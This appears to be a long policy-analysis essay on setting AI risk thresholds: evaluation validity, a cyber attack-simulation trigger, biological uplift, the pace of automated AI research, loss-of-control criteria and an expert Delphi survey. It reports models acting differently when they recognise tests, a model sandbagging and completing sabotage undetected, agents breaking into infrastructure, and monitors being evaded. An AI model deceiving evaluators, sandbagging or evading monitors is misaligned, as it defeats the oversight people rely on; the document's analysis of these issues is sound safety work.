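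There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognize that they may be in a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. The rate in real use could therefore be higher than 0.4%.

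The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Astra could even underperform without being detected when instructed to. Running more trials does not solve this problem, because even three million trials without a failure are little evidence about real use if the model recognizes each one as a test.

Testers can also set traps, known as honeypots, in which a model seems to have a chance to cause harm unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart note that a honeypot can expose a misaligned model, but good behavior in one doesn't show that a model is aligned, because it may have detected the trap. They think nobody yet has a method, even in theory, for establishing that a model would behave well in situations it has never encountered.

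### Whether safety belongs to the model or its use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this testing wrongly treats safety as a property of the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. The text may be identical in both cases, and whether it does harm depends on how people use it and what protects the recipients. They would therefore put most defenses against misuse outside the model, for example in email systems that detect phishing.

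A small comparison by the research group FAR.AI partly supports them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models on dangerous chemistry knowledge and on how often they complied with dangerous requests. Their cut-offs, which they called arbitrary, were 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

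Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 appeared safe as a controlled online service if OpenAI kept the weights secure. Their verdict therefore covered the model, its safeguards and how people could access it. o1 and GPT-4o would have appeared equally dangerous on a test of knowledge alone.

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some dangers depend much less on the setting. Detailed help with making a pathogen is dangerous almost wherever someone receives it, and outside defenses such as vaccines can take a long time to develop. Barnett and Thiergart add that a powerful misaligned model could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, before the developer releases it.

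Judging a model by its expected use also lets the developer predict a use that suits it. xAI dismissed the poor honesty result of Grok Code Fast 1 because it expected people to use the model for programming. Yet xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that people can also use it as a general-purpose chat model. xAI also called the risk low because the model had weaker dual-use abilities than Grok 4. This reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on what customers choose to do.

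Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test can certify a model for every use. A pass should apply only to a stated combination of model, safeguards, tools and access. Tests of the model alone are still worthwhile where an ability would be dangerous in almost any setting, or where the model might act without a user.

### What a test needs before its pass mark deserves trust

A standard should begin with the claim that a pass is supposed to support. In place of "fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries", the claim might be that people without specialist training, using the public service in any language it supports, cannot get the critical steps for a listed weapon unless they spend more than a stated sum. A regulator could derive that sum from a threat model, and critics could dispute it. Before anybody treated a pass as evidence for the claim, the testers would have to show several things:

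1. The score predicts the harm. Novices could attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the help of different models, and those using models that passed should do clearly worse than those using models that failed.
2. The testers tried at least as hard as likely attackers would. They should report their hours, tools and budget, and repeat the test when better tools appear.
3. The sample is large enough for the claimed rate. It should consist of distinct prompts, and the report should give the upper bound as well as the observed rate.
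4. The test covers the conditions of use, including long conversations, other languages and work as an agent.
5. The model behaves in the test as it does in use. Testers could compare its answers with samples from real use, and check whether the score changes when they make the scenarios more realistic.
6. The developer cannot adjust the result. Someone else should hold the questions and fix the grading in advance, and any change in the grading should come with scores under both the old and the new rules.

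Evaluators could probably meet most of these conditions today when the threat is amateurs misusing a monitored service. Doing so would make the test slower and more expensive, which would remove part of its original appeal. General testing and reporting practices, like those in the Delphi study, would help with several of the conditions but cannot show that a particular score predicts a particular harm.

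Nobody can yet meet the fifth condition for a capable model that might act on its own. A pass mark can still be useful for such a model, as long as passing isn't taken as proof of safety. The developer should hold back a model that attacks its surroundings in a test, because it has shown that it can and will do so. If the model doesn't attack them, the developer should only move on to examining it more closely.

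## Whether common thresholds can be set for different dangers

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues examined whether a regulator could use one kind of threshold for hacking, biological weapons and automated research. They compared the leading companies' thresholds for all three dangers and looked for a common minimum for each. They arrived at a workable test for cyberattacks and a rule about the speed of progress for automated research, but no number for biology.

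### A trigger for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues wanted a cyber test that the best models had not yet mastered, that other groups had checked, and that resembled a real attack. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because models already solved about 93% of it, and OpenAI's in-house version of another test because nobody had independently checked it. They chose a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The UK's AI Security Institute has run the simulation on successive models, but nobody has yet independently replicated the results.

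| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The proposed trigger is any full completion within a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-4o's average comes from a budget of 10 million. The rule has to specify a budget because models keep getting further as they use more tokens, with no sign of leveling off. If a model met the trigger, its developer would have to add stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues prefer a threshold between "never" and "sometimes" to one at, say, 5%, because people would argue endlessly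 about the 5%.

The two models released in April 2026 show why a common trigger would be useful. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber capabilities and added matching safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulation but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. The proposed rule would have applied to both models.

The trigger's statistics need more work. Anterola and colleagues want to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, so they would apply the trigger only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. But a single success is enough to meet that condition, because a model whose true rate was zero could never complete the attack. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is about 0.25%, and with no successes it is exactly zero.

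The more serious problem concerns models that never succeed. A model with a true completion rate p fails all ten attempts with probability (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of about 26%, which is higher than the rate observed for GPT-5.5. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, but it is too rough for so few attempts.) Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but 10 or 15 failures are too few to establish this. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail to set off the trigger in about one evaluation in nine, and a model with a true rate of 5% would fail to do so in about three out of five.

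Developers would have to fix the number of attempts in advance, but the proposal doesn't say how many. A company that chose ten would have a better chance of escaping the trigger than one that chose fifty. Reversing the burden of proof would be safer, so that a model is exempt only if the upper end of the interval is below a stated rate. A developer would need 59 attempts without a success to rule out a rate of 5%. The choice of 5% would again be open to dispute, but using a small number of attempts only makes that dispute harder to see, without settling it.

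The trigger also came too late to serve as a warning, because models from two leading developers had already crossed it. Anterola and colleagues suggest higher triggers for models that find unknown flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets. These higher triggers matter more now, but they don't yet have pass marks.

### From a completed attack to a dollar limit

Anterola and colleagues also estimated how much damage a model like Mythos Preview might add, since completing a simulated attack is not itself a harm. They divided the estimated annual global cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion, among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiplied the number of extra attempts AI would make possible by the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

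One estimate of the harm from password phishing assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI. With AI, there would be 20% more, or 16 million extra attempts. If 12% of these succeeded at a cost of $10,000 each, the total would be $19.2 billion. The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, so it assumes that criminals who would have attacked anyway get no help from the model.

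The damage from all ten kinds adds up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the amount of damage at which laws in California and New York treat an AI risk as catastrophic. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows to keep damage below $1 billion, or to about 0.74% to keep it below $500 million.

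| Who can use the model | Assumed exposure, compared with public access | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Close to zero | Under $0.01 billion |

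Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exposure figures themselves. They also adjusted the ten kinds of attack to make the total match the $500 billion. Vetted access stays below the limit largely because they assumed that vetting, monitoring and other controls would together remove 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled criminals. If these controls let through a little over three times as much risk as assumed, vetted access would exceed the limit too. They call the 1.5% a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing safeguard reaches it.

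The figure for internal use is also doubtful because it accounts for theft and dishonest employees but not for a model that attacks outside systems itself. OpenAI's agents did this when they compromised Hugging Face during a test.

The dollar estimate also gives little support to the trigger. By this method, a model that never completed the network attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the limit. Almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware and similar crimes that the simulation doesn't measure. Anterola and colleagues accept this and say the trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That is reasonable, but the case for the trigger then rests on a judgment that completing the attack is an important step, rather than on a limit on harm.

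Even for the kind of break-in that the simulation does represent, the analysis has two very different success rates. The simulation gives 60% for Mythos Preview, while multiplying the estimated chances of each stage, taken from a study of ransomware, gives 8.4%. The analysis uses the 60% rate, which puts the added harm from advanced break-ins at $18 billion. The lower rate would reduce it to about $2.5 billion. The analysis also counts no benefit from defenders using AI. If defenders canceled out all the added harm from common crimes, the roughly $18 billion from advanced break-ins would still remain under the 60% assumption.

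The $1 billion in the California law refers to a single incident, whereas the estimate is a yearly total. A hundred thousand thefts of $10,000 each would reach $1 billion without anything most people would call a catastrophe. A 1-in-20 chance each year of a single $10 billion attack has an expected cost of only $500 million, so it would fall within a $1 billion yearly limit even though it is the kind of event the law is about. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the $1 billion only as a reference point. A real standard would need one limit for total damage and another for the chance of a very large incident.

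No one could observe whether a model had stayed within a yearly limit of $1 billion, because that is 0.2% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Cyber has the best data of the dangers that Anterola and colleagues consider. Even so, the data can support a test of ability and a rough ranking of release conditions, but not a verdict that depends on the exact dollar figure.

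### What biology lacks

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues kept the expected-harm formula but measured harm in deaths and injuries instead of dollars. They could not supply values for the formula's terms. Analysts can use breach reports and victim surveys to correct a bad estimate about cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure their rate. Experts can estimate how a hypothetical attacker would fare, but nobody can check those estimates against real attacks.

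No existing test does for biology what the network simulation does for cyberattacks. Such a test would have to distinguish between the best models, have been checked by more than one organization, and cover the whole path from an idea to harm. Models score close to the maximum on some written tests of knowledge, so these tests no longer separate the models well. Harder tests of laboratory troubleshooting still do, but they cover only part of the path.

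Trials that measure how much a model helps people come closest to a common threshold. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that the company had set as a warning level. Opus 4.6 then appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences could easily be noise, and nobody outside the company can repeat the trials to check. Opus 4.6 might also have recognized the trial and given less help than it could.

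A single score for the whole path also hides which stage the model helps with, which greatly affects the risk. If people complete one stage of a task half the time and the other 1% of the time, their overall chance of success is 0.5%. Perfect help with the easier stage would raise it to only 1%, while help that raised the harder stage from 1% to 10% would raise it to 5%. Most biological tests measure information, but access to materials and practical skill are still the main obstacles. Anterola and colleagues needed careful expert estimates of how much AI helps at those harder stages, but couldn't find any. They add that specialized biological models and laboratory automation are weakening these obstacles, so people can rely on them only temporarily.

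They describe the threshold they would set if they had these estimates. A computer would combine the experts' ranges into many simulated outcomes, and the threshold would apply if the increase in an attacker's chance of success was above a chosen level, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile. A one-in-ten chance that the model more than doubles the attacker's chance of success would then be enough. This is suitably cautious about uncertainty, and nobody has to know the number of attackers or the harm they would do. But a rule about doubling treats a rise from one in a million to two in a million like a rise from 1% to 2%, which is Koessler and colleagues' objection to proportional limits.

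The three companies' similar wording does little to establish a common threshold if a company can't apply its own wording literally. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that, on a literal reading of its higher threshold, many models already gave "significant help" toward novel weapons. The company considered this reading a poor guide to the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text.

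Some of the missing groundwork may come from a group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the participants work for organizations that test models in China, the European Union, the UK and the United States. They plan to match published tests to publicly documented threat models, check whether the tasks measure what they are supposed to and whether repeated tests give consistent scores, and study how benchmark results relate to trials with people. Their first products should include a reporting template, a common classification of tests and a list of research priorities.

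A planned exercise may be the most useful tool for setting a threshold. Everyone will receive the same finding and decide what to do about safeguards, deployment and release. The organizers want to learn whether people reach different decisions because they interpret the evidence differently, have different attackers in mind or apply different decision rules, since these causes of disagreement are currently hard to tell apart.

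However, the group will not test or certify individual models, and its plans don't include the stage-by-stage estimates that Anterola and colleagues need. NTI also cautions that none of the evaluations it covers directly measures biological risk. A separate European consortium led by FAR.AI is working on the risk modeling. Until someone produces those estimates, a numerical threshold for biology would mostly be a guess. Developers can still apply precautionary safeguards, as several already do.

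### Measuring a break in the rate of progress

Automated AI research is not an attack, so there are no attempts or victims to count. It is dangerous partly because faster progress would leave people less time to prepare for every other danger. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose to measure the speed of progress itself:

1. Score each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, can add harder benchmarks as models improve.
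2. Choose a fixed period in the past and calculate r₀, the number of points per year that the company's best models gained during it.
3. Compare the newest leading model with one that the company released at least three months earlier. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the current rate is

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old),

and the company crosses the threshold when r / r₀ is at least 5.

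In the companies' policies, OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months, and Anthropic's is two years' worth of progress in one year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds amount to 12 months' worth of extra progress: (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 for OpenAI and (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 for Anthropic. Google DeepMind's policy refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either threshold.

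Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version because a company has to be further along to reach it, so every company has in effect already accepted it. This makes the rule easy to agree on but weak. A company that progressed at four times the old rate for a year would gain three extra years' worth of progress, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, without triggering the common threshold.

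They tried the rule on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in the 134 days since Opus 4.5, or 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 2024 and early 2025, the models had gained about 16.4 points a year. The later rate is 2.7 times the earlier one, well below the threshold of five. Mythos Preview would have needed a gain of about 30 points to cross it.

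That verdict depends heavily on the baseline. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and the baseline that Anterola and colleagues used falls almost entirely after this change. If Anthropic's rate had also increased 1.9-fold then, a baseline from the earlier period would be about 8.6 points a year, and the ratio for Mythos Preview would be 5.1, enough to cross the threshold. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's scores come from its own version of the index, but a common rule has to specify the baseline years as well as the multiple.

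Short periods also magnify errors in the yearly rate. Epoch AI's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 extends roughly three points in each direction, and an error of three points over 134 days changes the yearly rate by about 8 points, half the baseline. The index may also miss much of what matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that when its researchers tried six models on their own everyday work, none, including the two that lead the index, met the standard they expect of an employee. It helps that the rule uses only the rate of change and not the absolute level of ability, but not if models are improving faster on benchmarks than at real research.

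### Whether the warning would come in time

A model's score reflects research done by people and older models. The new model can speed up research only once it exists, so the rule always measures past progress. By the time a fivefold rate had lasted three months, the company would have made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress. The rule also relies on release dates, but a company may use a model internally well before releasing it, or delay the release to stay under the threshold.

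METR staff, who could look at unreleased models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is based on scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

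Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The unreleased models seem to matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included.

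None of METR's estimates comes near five, so the common threshold would have given no warning. Anthropic's stricter threshold did better, but its warning came late. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That judgment came almost four months after 15 July, even though the assessors had far more access than an ordinary auditor. Anthropic concluded the same month that it had met the threshold.

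Companies could get an earlier signal by measuring how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this in September. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated how much of it AI did, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

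A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is a much stronger warning than a ratio of 1.9. But the measure relies on Claude to grade Claude, so a common standard would need human raters to check a sample. It also counts work rather than progress, since an agent can lead a quarter of the tasks while people still do the ones that determine how fast the project moves.

OpenAI's figures show the same gap between activity and progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in its research organization. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will keep pace with such numbers.

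EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October, agents were completing 35% of tasks of that length without help, up from 13% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. An average over all tasks would hide such differences, and the slow tasks may be the ones that limit the pace of research. If AI makes four fifths of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes research about 3.6 times faster.

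Researchers disagree widely about how to convert gains in staff productivity into gains in overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean roughly a fortyfold speed-up of people's work, and guesses that fivefold would be enough. Because these figures differ by a factor of eight, nobody can use a productivity figure as a precise threshold. METR (2026) also found that an employee survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

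Measuring the abilities directly is also becoming harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

An early warning would therefore have to combine several imperfect measures. Regulators could require an outside review when either the share of AI-led work or the rate of progress on internal models passes a fairly low threshold, such as a doubling. They could keep the fivefold rate as the threshold for making a company stop and justify itself. The lower threshold would cause many false alarms, but a review is far less disruptive than a halt.

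The response also has to apply to the whole company, not just to one model. When OpenAI restricted work with Astra in August, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected training workloads fell by 59% within a week, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Restricting one model may have been adequate for containing Astra's hacking abilities, but it would do little to slow automated research.

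### A criterion for loss of control

A threshold for loss of control is even harder to set, because the expected-harm formula starts with the number of attempts. In misuse, that number depends on how many people want to cause harm, but when a model acts on its own, it depends on the model's tendencies, how often it has the opportunity and whether anything stops it. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so analysts have no past rate to start from. Asking experts about hypothetical human attackers is not much help either, because the attacker would be the model being tested.

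The record of small incidents, however, is growing. OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Epoch AI reported three events in October in which agents probed its website and attempted exploits while another organization was testing them. A criterion could begin with incidents like these if everyone counted the same things, which might include an agent entering a system without permission, disabling a monitor, or continuing to run after someone tried to shut it down.

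Incident counts are useful only if people also know how many opportunities there were for incidents and how many incidents went undetected. Anthropic has published some of this information. IT之家 reports that the company analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, and that a monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. The figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones the monitor missed.

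The second number can be estimated if testers plant dangerous actions and see what share c the monitor catches. If it blocked B real ones, the number it missed is about

B × (1 − c) / c.

If a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous actions has blocked 1,000 of them, it would have missed about 10. A monitor that catches 90% would have missed about 111. These estimates hold only if real dangerous actions are as easy to catch as the ones planted to test the monitor. A model that hides its actions would be harder to catch, and adding a second monitor might not help, because a model clever enough to deceive one may well deceive both.

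Even with a perfect count of incidents, researchers would not know how a small one might grow into a catastrophe, or whether the next model will behave like the current one. So they can't yet justify a criterion for loss of control that is stated as a probability. The criterion could instead require stronger controls once a model is able to evade ordinary ones, even if it has never tried. The developer would then have to show that its monitors catch a stated share of planted attempts designed by outsiders. OpenAI would have found this difficult with Astra, which sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected when testers told it to. After any confirmed serious incident, the developer would also have to suspend the affected work until someone independent had investigated.

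Such a rule sets a minimum for the controls but does not measure the risk that remains. It could also fail badly if the first serious incident were the catastrophe itself, so the requirement has to apply once a system has the dangerous ability, before any incident occurs.

### What different dangers can share

Anterola and colleagues leave open the possibility of a single limit on harm for both cyber and biological misuse, because officials already have methods for expressing deaths in dollars. But the evidence is too uneven to use such a limit now.

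| Danger | What a threshold could use today | What could correct a wrong estimate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Completion of a simulated attack | Records of incidents and losses | Measured effects of safeguards and vetting |
| Biological weapons | Precautionary judgment from partial tests | Very little | Estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages |
| Automated research | Speed of progress and share of AI-led work | Scores and records from inside companies | How far AI is the cause, and what harm follows |
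| Loss of control | Ability to evade controls, and planted tests of monitors | Small incidents | Whether small incidents predict large ones |

Setting the same numerical limit for the dangers in all four rows would make the standards look consistent when they are not. If the limit were one expected death a year, for instance, researchers could roughly estimate the figure for one danger but would have to make it up for another.

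The same safeguards won't work for every danger either. Keeping a model inside the company greatly reduces the number of criminals who can use it, but does nothing about automated research, which takes place inside the company anyway. A model that might escape human control could also do so from inside the company. A standard that applied only at public release would miss both of these dangers.

The rules for producing and judging evidence can be much more alike across dangers than the thresholds themselves. Every threshold needs a fixed baseline, a stated budget for each test and enough trials to support the claim. Developers could face the same burden of proof for every danger, so that a test that finds no danger exempts a model only if it was capable of finding it. Outside assessors could have the same right to see unreleased models and to say when a company's redactions affect their conclusions.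 Regulators could also use one definition of catastrophe for every danger, such as more than 50 deaths from a single incident, while the triggers and safeguards differ.

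## How far experts agree on the dangers and the acceptable risk

Two experts can read the same test report and disagree about whether to release the model. They may disagree about facts, such as how likely the model is to help someone carry out an attack. They may disagree about methods, for instance whether an expert's estimate counts as evidence when nobody can check it against past attacks. Or they may disagree about values, including how much risk the benefits justify and who may impose that risk on others.

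Research can settle many disagreements about facts, at least where harm happens often enough to measure. It can settle some disagreements about methods, by showing that one kind of test predicts real outcomes better than another. It can't establish what chance of a disaster is worth accepting in return for better medicine.

Research can sometimes keep a disagreement about values from affecting the decision, though. Under the rule p > S / (S + D), an expert who thinks that passing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as delaying a safe one would hold a model back if the probability of danger was above 1%. A colleague who thinks it would do 9 times as much harm would hold it back only above 10%. Suppose the first expert estimates the probability at 2% and the colleague at 5%. The first would hold the model back and the colleague would release it, even though the colleague thinks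 it more likely to be dangerous. If research then showed that the probability was 0.5%, both would release the model, and if it was 20%, both would hold it back, without either changing their values. If it was 3%, they would still disagree, even if both were certain of the figure.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, who considered 24 dangers in three rounds between September and November 2025. About 79% completed all three rounds.

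For each danger they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no further safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

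| Danger | Average chance of catastrophe with no further safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

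The fourth row is the closest to loss of control, since it includes AI systems that seek power or copy themselves. With no further safeguards, 18 of the 24 dangers averaged at least 10%. With pragmatic safeguards, all 24 still averaged at least 5%. These figures can't be added together because the dangers overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows.

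The averages may be too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than other experts, and participants rated only the dangers they claimed expertise in. Specialists also often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these aren't directly comparable with the averages because they cover far worse events. One tournament counted only catastrophes that killed hundreds of millions of people.

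An average also hides how far apart the individual answers were. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which looks fairly narrow, but it describes the uncertainty in the average and not the range of opinion. If all 120 participants who claimed expertise in this danger rated it, the standard deviation of their answers was roughly

(26.4 − 16.9) / (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points.

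Nobody can answer below zero, so a spread larger than the average suggests many low answers and some very high ones. For example, if four in five experts said 8% and the fifth said 75%, the average and the spread would both roughly match the study's. This is only a reconstruction, but it fits the study's finding that participants disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

### Where the panel converged

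Participants agreed more about who was vulnerable to the dangers and who was responsible for addressing them. They rated both on five-point scales. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. (A supplement to the study gives 50% instead of 60%.) For nearly every danger, participants rated users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

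Agreement was greatest at the ends of the scale. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scoring rule probably explains part of this gap. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the participants answered 5, so the item is close to the 60% required for consensus. But a median of 3 can occur when very few people answer 3.

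The researchers set no cut-off for consensus on the probabilities because participants had spread their points over several levels of harm, and forcing them to choose one would have discarded their uncertainty. They also considered the usual cut-offs unsuitable for continuous distributions. These are good reasons. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance and someone who gives it 30% might both consider "substantial" harm the most likely outcome, and a cut-off based on the most likely level would count them as agreeing. But a regulator who wanted to set a numerical limit on risk would still need to know how close two probabilities must be to count as agreement, which the researchers did not establish.

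The researchers think the disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, so better evidence could reduce it, while the disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. For instance, if many AI agents interact and cause an accident, people can agree on exactly what happened and still dispute whether the company that supplied the computing power should share the blame.

Participants disagreed more about the chance of catastrophe where there was no historical record to start from, as with dangerous capabilities or AI that pursues its own goals. Some of the disagreement may also have come from interpreting the question differently. Some participants doubted that AI has goals of its own, while another counted a coding agent that deletes a company's data during a task as AI pursuing its own goals. One participant asked what baseline to use, giving the example of a formula that overestimates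 kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The count could include all of the resulting deaths, or only those beyond what the most plausible alternative would have caused. Developers face the same choice when they calculate marginal risk.

The $100 billion mark for catastrophe is ambiguous too. The scale describes this level as economic collapse, but cybercrime already costs an estimated $500 billion a year. If AI caused 4% of that over five years, the total would reach $100 billion without any collapse. An expert who adds up ordinary crimes might therefore call a catastrophe likely, while one who imagines a single devastating attack calls it unlikely, even if both expect the same future.

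### Risk that nobody voted on

The study did not ask participants how much risk was acceptable. A summary by the same team, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. The researchers, not the participants, made that judgment by comparing AI with other industries.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, since 1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.021. That is about 2,000 times the upper boundary in the UK's draft nuclear principles for accidents that kill 100 or more people (1 in 100,000 a year). Even if the panel's figure were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be about 20 times that boundary.

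If that boundary is the right one for AI, experts can disagree widely about the facts and still agree that the risk is too high. But someone could reasonably object to applying a limit for one power station to a technology that people use worldwide and that could bring much larger benefits. The catastrophes in the Delphi study also include financial losses and damage to democracy, which the nuclear limit doesn't cover. Better estimates of the probability wouldn't settle whether the comparison is fair.

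Even full agreement among the panel would have been weak evidence of whether developers would accept a limit, because only nine participants (4% of those who named a type of employer) said they worked for frontier AI companies.

### Why agreement on testing doesn't produce a pass mark

Experts agree much more about what developers should do than about how much risk they should accept. In May 2023, before any company had adopted an if-then policy, Schuett and colleagues published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey of 51 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. About 98% agreed that the companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and the same share supported tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits.

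Experts need only believe that some result might change the decision to support a test. The cautious expert and the colleague in the earlier example would both want one, because the result could move the probability of danger below 1% or above 10%. To agree on a pass mark, they would also have to agree on what a given score implies about harm, how much to allow for abilities the testers missed, and how to weigh a delay against a disaster.

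People can also support the same test because they expect different results. A critic may hope it will stop a release, while a developer expects the model to pass. Both can support testing in general without saying what should happen after a bad result. The Evals-Consensus panel likewise agreed on a larger share of the general practices than of the detailed items under them.

The near-unanimity among experts in 2023 gave regulators good reason to require risk assessments before anyone had settled what the assessments had to show. But it did not justify treating a model as safe enough just because its developer had done an assessment.

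### Missing consensus and poor practice

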